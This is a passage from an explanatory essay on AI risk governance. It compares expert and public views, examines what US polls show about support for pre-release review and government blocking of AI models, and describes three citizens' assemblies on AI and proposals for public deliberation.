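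The experts also gave risk less weight than the public did. A given rise in perceived risk lowered their overall judgement of a scenario by only about half as much. How heavily to count a risk is a value judgement, so experts who decided for everyone would be applying their own weighting. Familiarity may explain the difference, as Brauner and colleagues suggest, but it can make people complacent as well as better informed.

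Another result supports the technocrat. Among the public, people who saw more benefit in AI tended to see less risk, with a correlation of −0.64. Among experts, the correlation was only −0.30. A technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, and experts seem to have found it easier to judge the two separately. But the study measured quick reactions to one-line scenarios. Its experts came from the researchers' own contacts and from invitations to published authors, two thirds of them were from Germany, and 11 claimed no more than basic knowledge of AI. It is also unclear what respondents took "risk" to mean. Both groups gave the destruction of humanity a lower risk rating than AI that supervises people's private lives, presumably because many took into account how unlikely they thought it was.

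Experts may see more benefit in AI than the public does without being more hostile to regulation. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) compared surveys from spring 2021 of 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who had just finished a course on AI. On a five-point scale, the students' support for the use of AI was 1.17 points higher than the public's, and their support for its "careful management" was 0.28 points higher. Their support for government regulation of AI differed from the public's by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

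Similarly, in a statistical model of the public's answers, people who expected AI to benefit them or society were much more likely to support its use, but this expectation had far less effect on whether they wanted it managed or regulated. Cultural values and demographic traits mattered more directly. Older and more conservative respondents, for example, were less keen on both AI and government regulation of it. So someone who wants AI regulated has not necessarily overlooked its benefits, and persuading the public that AI is useful would probably do little to change its views on regulation.

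These "experts" were students, most of whom worked in computing and only 12% directly in AI. There were too few of them for O'Shaughnessy and colleagues to fit the same model to their answers, and the surveys predate ChatGPT. Published AI researchers may differ, especially about which institutions to trust. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) surveyed 524 of them in 2019 and compared some of their answers with those of the US public. According to O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' summary, the researchers, unlike the public, trusted scientific and international organisations more than their own governments to develop and manage AI. People who prefer an international scientific body may still accept regulation by their own government, but would perhaps give it less discretion.

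### What expert disagreement does to the technocratic claim

A government that wants to defer to experts has to decide which ones. Field asked respondents how far they agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and people in industry 3.57. An agency that recruited only from one group might block models that an agency staffed by the other would approve, and both could truthfully claim to be following expert opinion. Whoever appointed the staff would therefore decide much of the policy. No single expert can claim deference on the chance of catastrophe while equally qualified colleagues give estimates a hundred times higher or lower.

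None of this makes lay estimates better. When doctors disagree, a patient has reason to ask for more tests but is no better able to make the diagnosis. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when a model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The strongest models already often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day, though not necessarily 80% of the time, so the public's date looks much too late and the experts' date may also be too late. If the public expects dangerous abilities to arrive a decade from now, it could easily set its limits too late, even if its values are sound.

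Technical knowledge helps most where forecasters soon learn whether they were right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the predictions of a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability were mostly accurate, but those for measures of risk had mixed success. Three quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, and a good record of predicting the next year's test scores is little evidence of whether those estimates are right.

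The same distinction applies to release decisions. Experts can try a new attack on a safeguard and see whether it works, or rerun a test with better tools and see whether the score rises. They have a strong claim to be believed on such questions, and a voter who overruled them would usually be wrong. But they have not been able to check their judgments about AI catastrophes in this way. A panel drawn from several camps could honestly give a government no more than a wide range of estimates, with the reasons for each. Its members could not work out from their technical skill how cautious the government should be when the range is that wide.

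## What do polls show about public support for government approval?

Large majorities of Americans want someone to check powerful AI models before companies release them, and most want the government to be able to stop a dangerous one. Pollsters have rarely asked how much risk people would accept.

Few polls cover government approval, in which a model needs official permission before its release. Most cover related policies, such as a review with no stated consequence, a power to stop a model already found to be dangerous, or tests by outside experts. Someone could support any one of these and oppose the others, so the wording of the question matters as much as the percentage.

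### Reviewing a model and blocking it

Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports the highest figures. The polling company surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June at its own expense. It found that 89% supported requiring independent third-party review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and the same share supported making companies publish their safety test results. It also found that 80% supported giving the federal government authority to block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

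Respondents had to support or oppose each proposal and could not say they were unsure. They could do so on another question, which asked who should generally have the final say when the government and AI companies disagree about safety. On that question, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% were not sure. Among those who took a side, 75% chose the government, which is close to the 80% who would let it block a model. Some of that 80% may therefore have had no settled view and picked the answer that sounded safer.

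A week after the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's models, Verasight also asked whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model was safe. Most (56%) said they were not familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion, while 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

The AI Policy Institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters through online panels on 10 and 11 June for *AI Toplines* (2026). Voters first read that too much regulation could create red tape and slow innovation, but that the most advanced models might need a review like the one for new drugs. They then chose between two policies: 68% chose a formal review before companies could widely release such models, and 20% chose light-touch oversight, in which companies mostly test their own models and the government steps in after problems occur.

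The institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, which makes its poll a useful test of wording.

| What voters supported or chose | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety guardrails, rather than no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| A bill requiring companies to run safety tests before release | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| More safety review, rather than more focus on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% | 12% |
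| A formal review, rather than light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | 12% |
| Required review, rather than voluntary review | 65% | 22% | 14% |
| A formal review created by executive order | 65% | 19% | 15% |
| Government-led standards, rather than company-led ones | 62% | 24% | 14% |
| Tests by government experts for national security risks | 59% | 23% | 18% |

A majority of voters supported oversight in all eight questions. Six of the questions gave voters a reason to oppose it, so the result does not depend on one favorable wording. But the level of support varied by 19 points. It was 71% when companies would run the tests and 59% when government experts would. Those two questions differ in other ways too, and the margin of error is 4.2 points, but some voters who want tests seem wary of having officials run them.

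None of the eight questions specified what would happen to a model that did badly. Under "required review", as the poll described it, a developer would have to submit its model to the government before release, but it might then receive a critical report and release the model anyway. The 65% support for required review therefore doesn't measure support for government approval.

Support for a temporary ban on building AI systems more powerful than existing ones depended far more on the alternative. The ban was chosen by 63% of voters when the alternative was no regulation, but by only 21% when it was mandatory guardrails. A campaigner could therefore truthfully report either that most voters prefer a ban or that only a fifth do. The AI Policy Institute's own summary, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), highlights a smaller swing of the same kind. Support for keeping new data centers out of the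 respondent's community fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative changed from unregulated data centers to ones with AI safeguards.

### The Republican poll

In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), the polling firm Morning Consult asked 750 Republican voters from 8 to 10 May 2026, "Which approach would you prefer for oversight of advanced AI systems?" Of those voters, 71% said the law should require independent security testing for the most advanced systems, 17% preferred voluntary tests by companies, and 12% wanted no testing standards. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported that 71% preferred a mandatory testing process, but that sentence did not repeat that the poll covered only Republicans, so the widely shared result is easy to misread as a figure for all voters.

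This result cannot show what all voters think, but it is useful evidence about a party that usually likes regulation less. In the same poll, 81% said the federal government should have the authority to delay a release if national security experts determined that the system posed a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. The question covered only cases where the experts had reached a conclusion, so the result doesn't show what respondents would want the government to do if the experts were evenly split on whether the threat was serious. Such a split is likely, given how widely AI researchers disagree.

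Another question dealt more directly with government approval. Respondents could choose a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for new medicines, a rule that the government "must approve AI systems as safe and secure" before release, or neither. The FDA-style review got 50%, the approval rule 41% and "neither" 9%. The combined 91% for the first two is misleading because the question had no option for voluntary testing. Earlier in the poll, 29% of respondents had preferred voluntary tests or no standards, so at least 20% of the sample turned down a legal requirement in one question and picked a government requirement in the other. The FDA also approves medicines as well as reviewing them, so the two main options overlap and the 41% does not measure how many people want approval.

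### Sponsors and leading questions

Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for the policy it polled on. Rocco's *Republicans Overwhelmingly Back White House's AI Oversight Proposals* describes the group as a nonprofit dedicated to policy advocacy. In the week it published the poll, the group also sent the White House a letter recommending mandatory tests of frontier models. The AI Policy Institute is not neutral either. Its *New Polling* (2026) describes the institute's work as educating policymakers and the public about an "urgent need" in AI policy.

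A campaigning sponsor chooses its poll's questions, even if it hires a competent pollster and reports the answers honestly. The Republican poll introduced government testing as a plan that President Trump was considering, which probably helped it reach 77% support among Republicans. In September 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress asked whether AI companies should have to "prove their systems are safe" before release. In its *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), that question follows one about whether people could use AI to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users, after which few people would want to answer no. Engineers also cannot meet the standard in the question, because tests can reduce doubts about a model but not prove it safe.

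People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them, especially if they have no firm opinion, which survey researchers call agreement bias, or acquiescence. The AI Policy Institute asked voters whether they agreed with three statements about control, such as that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". Between 82% and 86% agreed, a larger share than supported oversight in any of the eight questions in the table. Part of the difference may reflect the content, because an off switch is appealing and has no obvious drawback. But one of the statements combined a claim that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI with a demand that Congress address it, and voters who accepted only one of the two could not say so.

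A pollster can measure agreement bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If 85% of one half agree that AI needs an off switch and 40% of the other half agree that it doesn't, at least some of the agreement comes from the question format. Neither Americans for Responsible Innovation nor the AI Policy Institute did this, although the institute's questions that ask people to choose between two policies avoid most of the problem.

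### After a briefing from both sides

Someone who answers a poll question in ten seconds may never have considered a reason against the proposal. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland therefore has people read a briefing and arguments on both sides before they answer. Experts from each side check that the briefing is accurate and the arguments are the strongest available.

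The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults taken between 30 July and 7 August 2025. One proposal would require a government test before anyone could use AI programs that make decisions with a large effect on people's lives, in areas such as health care, banking, hiring and criminal justice. The test would look for violations of regulations, biased decisions and security weaknesses. After a briefing, 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

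Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, including the argument that so much caution would hurt innovation. The arguments in favour convinced 77% to 84%. If 69% accepted one of the objections and 79% still backed the test, at least 48% must have done both. Many people therefore supported the test despite seeing its drawbacks, which is better evidence of a considered opinion than a higher figure from a one-line question. Support also looks stable, since 81% had backed the same test in March 2024.

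Unlike "required review", the Maryland proposal is a form of government approval, because a program that failed the test could not go into use. But it covers software for decisions such as who gets a loan. An official can test a hiring program for bias by giving it thousands of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. Judging whether a frontier model would help someone start an epidemic is much harder, and a mistake in either direction could do far more damage. Someone who trusts the government to test hiring software may not trust it to judge frontier models. The respondents also came from online panels that people choose to join, and they read the material alone and could not question witnesses, as members of a citizens' assembly can.

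### Whom people would trust

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 72% of Americans in a nationally representative 2025 Gallup survey wanted independent experts to test and evaluate the safety of AI systems before release. 48% wanted the government to do this, and 37% wanted the companies themselves to. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some chose both independent experts and the government. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. The survey asked who should assess the risk, but not whether experts should also decide how much risk to accept.

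In the same survey, 54% said the government should write the rules, 53% wanted companies to create a shared set together, and 16% would let each company write its own. MediaPost's *Poll* (2026) reported that a larger majority, 74%, wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI in an October 2026 survey for the Harvard Center for American Political Studies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trusted independent experts outside both government and the AI industry to regulate AI. These answers are compatible only if voters imagine an agency run by people they consider independent. Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025) similarly reported that a Fox News poll showed broad support for caution but little agreement on who should regulate.

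Voters have little confidence in the politicians who would create such an agency. On 24–28 September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults which party would handle AI better. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% the Republicans more, and 39% neither. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports a similar result from a Reuters/Ipsos poll a week later, in which 57% of registered voters thought the Trump administration had not taken AI risks seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought so of Congress. These people may well want the government to have more power over AI without wanting the current government to use it.

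Researchers at RAND, a policy research organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026). Asked to rate the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems, 78% gave it six or more out of ten, including 48% who gave it a ten. Respondents then chose whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable systems. The options were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a partnership between government and business, a multinational partnership, no oversight, and "none of the above".

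"None of the above" was the most common answer. Among those who chose one of the six options, more than half picked one of the two partnerships, while the US government and private firms each had moderate support. People who thought monitoring was more important were more likely to choose a multinational partnership, and those who worried more about Chinese leadership in AI leaned towards the US government or private firms. International control was popular even though 72% of the sample rated the importance of American leadership in AI at six or more out of ten.

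Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. It could also mean distrust of every institution on the list, which would be a much bigger problem for a new regulator, and the survey can't distinguish between the two. The question also wasn't really about oversight. Someone who opposes officials operating a powerful AI model might still want them to inspect it, just as the FAA oversees airlines without flying their planes. So the moderate support for the US government in this survey doesn't contradict the majorities for government review in other polls.

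### When caution has a cost

Most poll questions about AI regulation do not mention a trade-off, but Gallup's survey included a general one between safety rules and speed. Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% preferred speed even if it meant fewer rules. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters favoured a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China.

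Support can fall when a poll states the tradeoff more specifically. *Poll* (2026), a news story from May, describes a survey that asked Trump voters to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China developed it faster, and developing it as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards. Those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement split evenly, 42% to 42%. Among his other voters, 54% chose safety. This shows only that one group is divided when safety competes with a goal it cares about, but a regulator would face the same sort of choice.

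Even a question about slower development is vague. Slower development could mean waiting two months for a better chatbot or ten years for a cancer drug, and it could bring higher prices or fewer jobs in the town where the developer has its offices. Respondents also lose nothing by choosing the cautious answer. If a regulator did delay a popular model, support for the delay might be much lower once people missed the model.

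### Broad concern and low priority

In Navigator Research's October 2026 poll, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less. Support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter regulation. It ran for six days and ended on 5 October, and 62% of voters in it feared that AI could escape control and endanger humanity's future, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

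In the AP-NORC poll, 64% of respondents said that AI was developing too fast (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation. Respondents could rate every goal as important, so these answers don't show which goals they would give up if they had to choose.

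A September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered voters seems to support democratic authority more directly. According to the summary in *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026), Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI development. But AI came last when the same voters considered 13 issues they might care about. The poll's sponsor was a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whose failed run for Congress had made him a target of the AI industry. If the question itself asked voters to choose between the public and billionaires, the result is unsurprising. The result also doesn't show whether voters want the public to decide through a referendum, an election or an agency.

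Other polls confirm that AI is a low priority. Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 8,559 people in January and found that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June, in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but only 6% put AI among their top two issues.

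People give a very different impression when a pollster asks about AI alone. Just before that survey, a Fox News poll found that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Presumably many of them would also have called several other issues urgent.

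The majorities for regulation may be shallow. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026) found in June and July that 24% of adults had heard little or nothing about AI. People in this group can say whether an independent review sounds sensible, but they may change their answer once there is a campaign against it. Jain and the other participants in a discussion of the extinction poll thought public opinion on AI was still forming and could change quickly in a crisis.

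People can sincerely support government approval of AI and still rank the issue low. Few voters would list aircraft certification among their top two issues, but most would be angry if the government abolished it. People can leave a subject to others because they expect somebody competent to handle it. A low ranking has a more direct effect on politicians, who can ignore a majority if almost nobody in it will change their vote over the issue.

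### What a majority can justify

A legislature that required independent review of frontier models could fairly say that most Americans agreed. Polls by campaigners and by organisations with no obvious stake find support for review in both parties, including when the question gives the case against it. Opponents can still argue that review would be a mistake, but not that it would impose a minority's fears on everyone else.

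Most people also support letting the government block a release, but only for models found to be dangerous. Under a blocking power, developers can release a model unless the government objects, whereas an approval requirement makes them wait until it agrees. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear, because an undecided agency would stop a release only if its approval were required. The polls provide little evidence about which rule people would prefer for frontier models.

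The finding that 72% want independent experts as testers is compatible with both democratic and technocratic authority. Experts could run the tests and leave the final decision to elected representatives, or they could make that decision too. The finding therefore doesn't show that the public endorses either arrangement as a whole.

A poll is also weak evidence that the public has authorised anything, as Estlund's comparison with a jury trial suggests. Unlike jurors, people who answer an online survey hear no evidence first, except perhaps in the Maryland study, and they know their answers will not bind anyone. Treating the result as a decision would give them a responsibility they never agreed to take. Polls are more useful for checking claims by politicians and companies about what the public wants.

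### What probability of catastrophe would people accept?

No American poll seems to have asked this directly. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) is typical in asking people how likely AI is to cause human extinction in the next decade or two. Respondents answered on a slider from 0% to 100% that started at zero, which may have lowered their estimates. They also rated how severe the effect would be and chose whether companies, national governments or international bodies should manage most of the risk. None of the questions covered what level of risk would be acceptable.

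The evidence closest to an answer comes from Australia, where concern about AI is also widespread. Lyons-Jones's *Artificial intelligence majority say risks outweigh benefits* reports that 64% of Australians in the 2026 Lowy Institute Poll said the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, up 12 points from 2024. A separate survey of 933 Australians, the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, presented respondents with numerical probabilities. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026).

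Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the university, presents the results in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026), an article that argues for more regulation. Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Four in five would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. 94% expected AI to meet or exceed the safety standards of commercial aviation.

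The first of these results is close to a risk threshold. Under the earlier release rule, someone refuses a 1% risk if they consider the catastrophe more than 99 times as bad as the promised benefits are good, and accepts it otherwise. Australians divided about evenly, so a government limit of 1% would have matched the middle of public opinion, but about half the country would have thought it reckless.

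The other answers imply different limits. People who support a delay prefer a 0.5% risk to a 5% risk, but they may not find 0.5% acceptable. Aviation is much safer than either. Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight, so someone who takes four flights a year for 50 years has a total risk of about one in 150,000. A 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone would be 750 times as high. It is also unclear how an aviation standard would apply to AI, because nobody has decided what corresponds to a single flight. Noetel's own comparison, in which AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than flying, relies on forecasters' estimates of catastrophe by 2100, which nobody can yet check.

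Even a clear public limit would leave open how to divide the permitted risk among all developers. Under a 1% limit on the total risk from advanced AI, for example, 50 powerful models with equal shares could each add only about 0.02 percentage points. Someone would have to decide whether equal shares were fair and what to do if the first ten models used up the whole 1%.

A better survey might ask people to choose between releases with different risks, benefits and delays, and word the questions differently for different groups. The wording could change the answers a lot, as it did when the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of extinction in odds instead of percentages. If answers about acceptable risk varied as much, a risk limit based on the poll would depend more on the format of the question than on respondents' beliefs about AI.

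## What have citizens' assemblies on AI done, and could one set a risk level?

Since 2023, randomly chosen residents of the United States, of French-speaking Switzerland and of one county in Washington State have met in citizens' assemblies to discuss AI. They agreed on many proposals for using and supervising it, but none of the three groups decided how much risk is acceptable. The organisers had set other questions, so this doesn't show that an assembly couldn't decide that.

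OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in autumn 2026 that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits" of AI. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. A pollster could ask the public how much risk to accept, but Frazier (2026) points out in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of how people would judge particular proposals. Members of a citizens' assembly, by contrast, hear evidence and argue with one another before they answer.

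### How an assembly works

The organiser of a citizens' assembly starts with a question and a population, then chooses the assembly's members from that population by lot. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, did this for the Swiss assembly. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses. Of the people who received a letter, 734 answered a questionnaire and 177 said they could attend all four days.

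Among those volunteers, 49% had a degree and 7% placed themselves clearly on the political right, compared with 44% and 11% of everyone who answered the questionnaire. The organisers therefore held a weighted draw that gave people from groups with too few volunteers a better chance of selection. Of the 40 people who took part, 37.5% had a degree and 8% were clearly on the right.

Weighting corrects only for traits that organisers measure. About one in 40 of the people invited volunteered, and they may have cared more about AI than their neighbours did, or had more free time. Payment helps people take part who couldn't otherwise afford to give up several weekends. In Snohomish County, north of Seattle, members received $500 each and the organisers provided childcare, according to KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026). A facilitator there said that ordinary public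 consultations tend to attract older, retired homeowners.

Members then hear from witnesses and question them. The Swiss members spent much of their first weekend on this, starting with a talk on how AI works and a discussion with two members of parliament. Between these sessions they worked in small groups, where people who would not speak in front of 40 strangers are more likely to be heard. The groups identified eight clusters of issues, which the assembly narrowed to five on the third day. On the fourth day each group drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, edited the wording and settled disagreements by vote.

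Voting rules differ between assemblies. In Snohomish County, members voted anonymously on their phones, and a recommendation needed 80% support to pass.

Finally, whoever has power over the subject responds to the assembly's proposals. The Snohomish County Council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the proposals, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. EPFL, as a university, had no such power, so it could only publish and circulate its assembly's report.

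### What the three assemblies proposed

Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University, ran the US Public Assembly on High Risk AI with the Center for New Democratic Processes in October 2023, according to Brookings. The table compares it with the two later assemblies.

| | United States | French-speaking Switzerland | Snohomish County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | November 2025 | May and June 2026 |
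| Members | 40 | 40 | 40 at the start; a later report counted 29 |
| Length | Eight days, online | Four days, in person | Three weekends, in person |
| Subject | Risks, benefits and responsibility in four uses of AI | The most important AI issues and what to do about them | How the county government should use AI |
| Result | Shared views on harms and accountability | 20 proposals | 35 recommendations |
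| Set an acceptable level of risk? | No | No | No, but members debated a maximum error rate |

The American members came from 21 states. They heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists, and considered AI systems built on search histories, health records, images of faces and administrative data. Zhang (2024), in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*, reports that the members recognised trade-offs in each area. For example, they valued AI that helps doctors with diagnosis but worried about wrong diagnoses and discrimination. Most wanted government agencies and courts, rather than developers, to determine who is accountable when an AI system causes harm.

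Members also agreed that a violation of someone's human or civil rights is a serious harm even when the system is "technically correct". This is a judgement about severity. A risk threshold also needs a judgement about how often such a violation would be tolerable, which members did not give. The four uses did not include dangers such as an AI-assisted biological attack.

By the end, nearly all the members said they knew enough to explain what AI is and does. This is encouraging, but they were rating their own knowledge, and explaining what AI does is much easier than judging whether a safety test was thorough. The assembly was a research project, and no government body was waiting for its conclusions. Zhang recommended that federal agencies try the method.

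The Swiss assembly had more freedom to discuss catastrophic risk, because its members chose their own issues. In a survey EPFL ran beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable. But the members' proposals were mostly about institutions and everyday harms. They wanted a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and a task force against cybercrime.

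They came closest to addressing risk when they called for limits on AI's ability to make decisions autonomously, and for an independent body to audit whether providers and users follow good practice. Neither proposal includes a threshold for autonomy or a failure rate that the auditor should tolerate. EPFL describes the results as a working basis for academic and political discussion.

The Snohomish assembly followed reports by the local news organisations KNKX and Cascade PBS that city officials in Washington State were using ChatGPT to write emails and speeches and to draft policy. The organisers mailed 15,000 letters, and 40 residents began work in May, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*, but KNKX counted 29. If the difference is due to people dropping out, the assembly lost more than a quarter of its members and some of the balance achieved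 by the draw.

Its 35 recommendations covered uses of AI and safeguards. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, county staff to disclose when they had used AI to answer an email, and residents to have legal recourse if the county leaked their data. A proposal to use AI as a tool for employees and never to replace a whole department or class of jobs failed with 79% of the vote, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted.

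During the discussions, one group proposed that the county should stop using any AI system that an audit found to have an error rate above 15%. Others thought this too lenient and suggested a limit closer to 5%. This was the closest any of the three assemblies came to setting a risk threshold, since the limit would have determined how often a system could fail before the county had to stop using it.

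An error rate doesn't measure severity, however. Snohomish County uses AI for office work and to suggest questions that its emergency operators should ask callers. At a 15% error rate, a tool that drafts emails would produce 150 faulty drafts in 1,000 uses, and staff could correct most of them. The same rate in the emergency tool could produce 150 bad suggestions during emergencies such as heart attacks. One limit for both would be too strict for the emails or too lax for the emergencies. The assembly also recommended an oversight board of technical experts, residents and county employees, and one member wanted the board to classify each system by its risk. Such a board could set different limits for different tools.

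The dispute is modest evidence that ordinary residents can argue sensibly about a numerical limit. An assembly on frontier AI would have a harder task, because an auditor can count the errors in a county's software but there are no past AI catastrophes to count.

Members presented their report to the council on 8 July, and the council recognised their work that month (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Councillors had said they would consider turning the recommendations into law. One councillor, Jared Mead, expected some ideas to be "crazy and unimplementable" and others to be excellent ideas the council could not have thought of.

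### How much power did the public get?

An organiser can run an excellent assembly and then ignore its recommendations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a scale of "democracy levels" that measures how much power a company or government has handed over. The scale is modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars, where control passes gradually from the driver to the machine. The table applies the six levels to a limit on AI risk.

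| Level | What the public process does | Example for a limit on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | A developer writes its own threshold |
| L1 | Informs the decision | An assembly recommends a limit, and the developer uses as much of the advice as it likes |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the authority amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The assembly's limit applies unless a regulator rejects it on stated grounds |
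| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The regulator must apply the limit if it is feasible and legal |
| L4 | Makes binding decisions and starts automatically when a stated condition is met | A new assembly reviews the limit whenever a model reaches a new capability threshold |
| L5 | Also decides when and how to hold such processes | Public bodies that check one another decide when and how to revisit the limit |

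Frontier developers have run or supported several public consultations, but none has gone beyond L1. In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked members of the public which AI risks mattered most to them. The project's *AI Risk Prioritization* describes OpenAI as a "committed audience", meaning that it promised to listen. Participants cared more about good governance than about specific risks, and worried about relying too much on a technology that people do not understand. The full report, *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), recommended that developers test for overreliance and monitor the effects of models after release. A ranking like this could help a developer decide which dangers to test for first, but it doesn't show how likely a danger would have to be to make a release unacceptable.

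Anthropic worked with the same nonprofit in 2023 to collect principles for its Claude models from about 1,000 Americans. The company removed duplicates, slightly reworded the principles and trained a research model on them. It later used one of the principles to train a model it released. Ovadya and colleagues say the exercise "informed" development, which corresponds to L1.

Meta held an online forum in 2022 on harassment in virtual reality, with nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries, and two smaller forums on generative AI in 2023 and 2024. Participants in the smaller forums discussed questions such as whether chatbots should tell users they are AI and how long they should keep data. Meta chose the subjects and kept the power to decide, so the forums were also at L1.

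The Snohomish assembly also belongs at L1, because the council promised to respond to its recommendations but didn't commit to following them. No authority had delegated anything to the American or Swiss assemblies, which had influence only if officials chose to read their reports.

Ovadya and colleagues don't think a higher level is always better, because binding a regulator to the decision of an unrepresentative or badly informed group could do real damage. They suggest the right level depends on the quality of the process, whether the authority can legally and practically commit itself to the result, and whether the public trusts it. An organisation could also use different levels for different decisions. In one of their examples, a developer uses L2 for decisions about releasing new models and L4 for its rules on how models should behave.

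### Landemore and Tang's proposals

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want public deliberation on a far larger scale. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) called for a global assembly on AI alongside local ones. By August 2026 Landemore thought there might not be time to begin that way. More than 200 economists and AI researchers had just signed a statement calling for urgent action by "economists, policymakers and technology leaders". She objected that the signatories mentioned society only as a beneficiary.

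In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore proposes a three-tier process whose fastest tier would start immediately.

- **Consultation by chatbot.** Companies would use products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want AI to do, what it should never do, and who should govern it. AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement within months, showing where regions disagree.
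- **Online deliberation.** People from around the world would discuss the draft with one another in real time, with AI systems as facilitators, and correct what the models had written.
- **Assemblies and referendums.** Countries and regions would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible. A global assembly, ideally convened by the United Nations, could then ratify, amend or replace the earlier drafts.

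The result would be a global constitution for AI. No court could enforce it, but Landemore expects it to gain influence as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments and campaigners would cite it and violating it would damage reputations. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is also trying to make community assemblies and global deliberation part of international AI governance.

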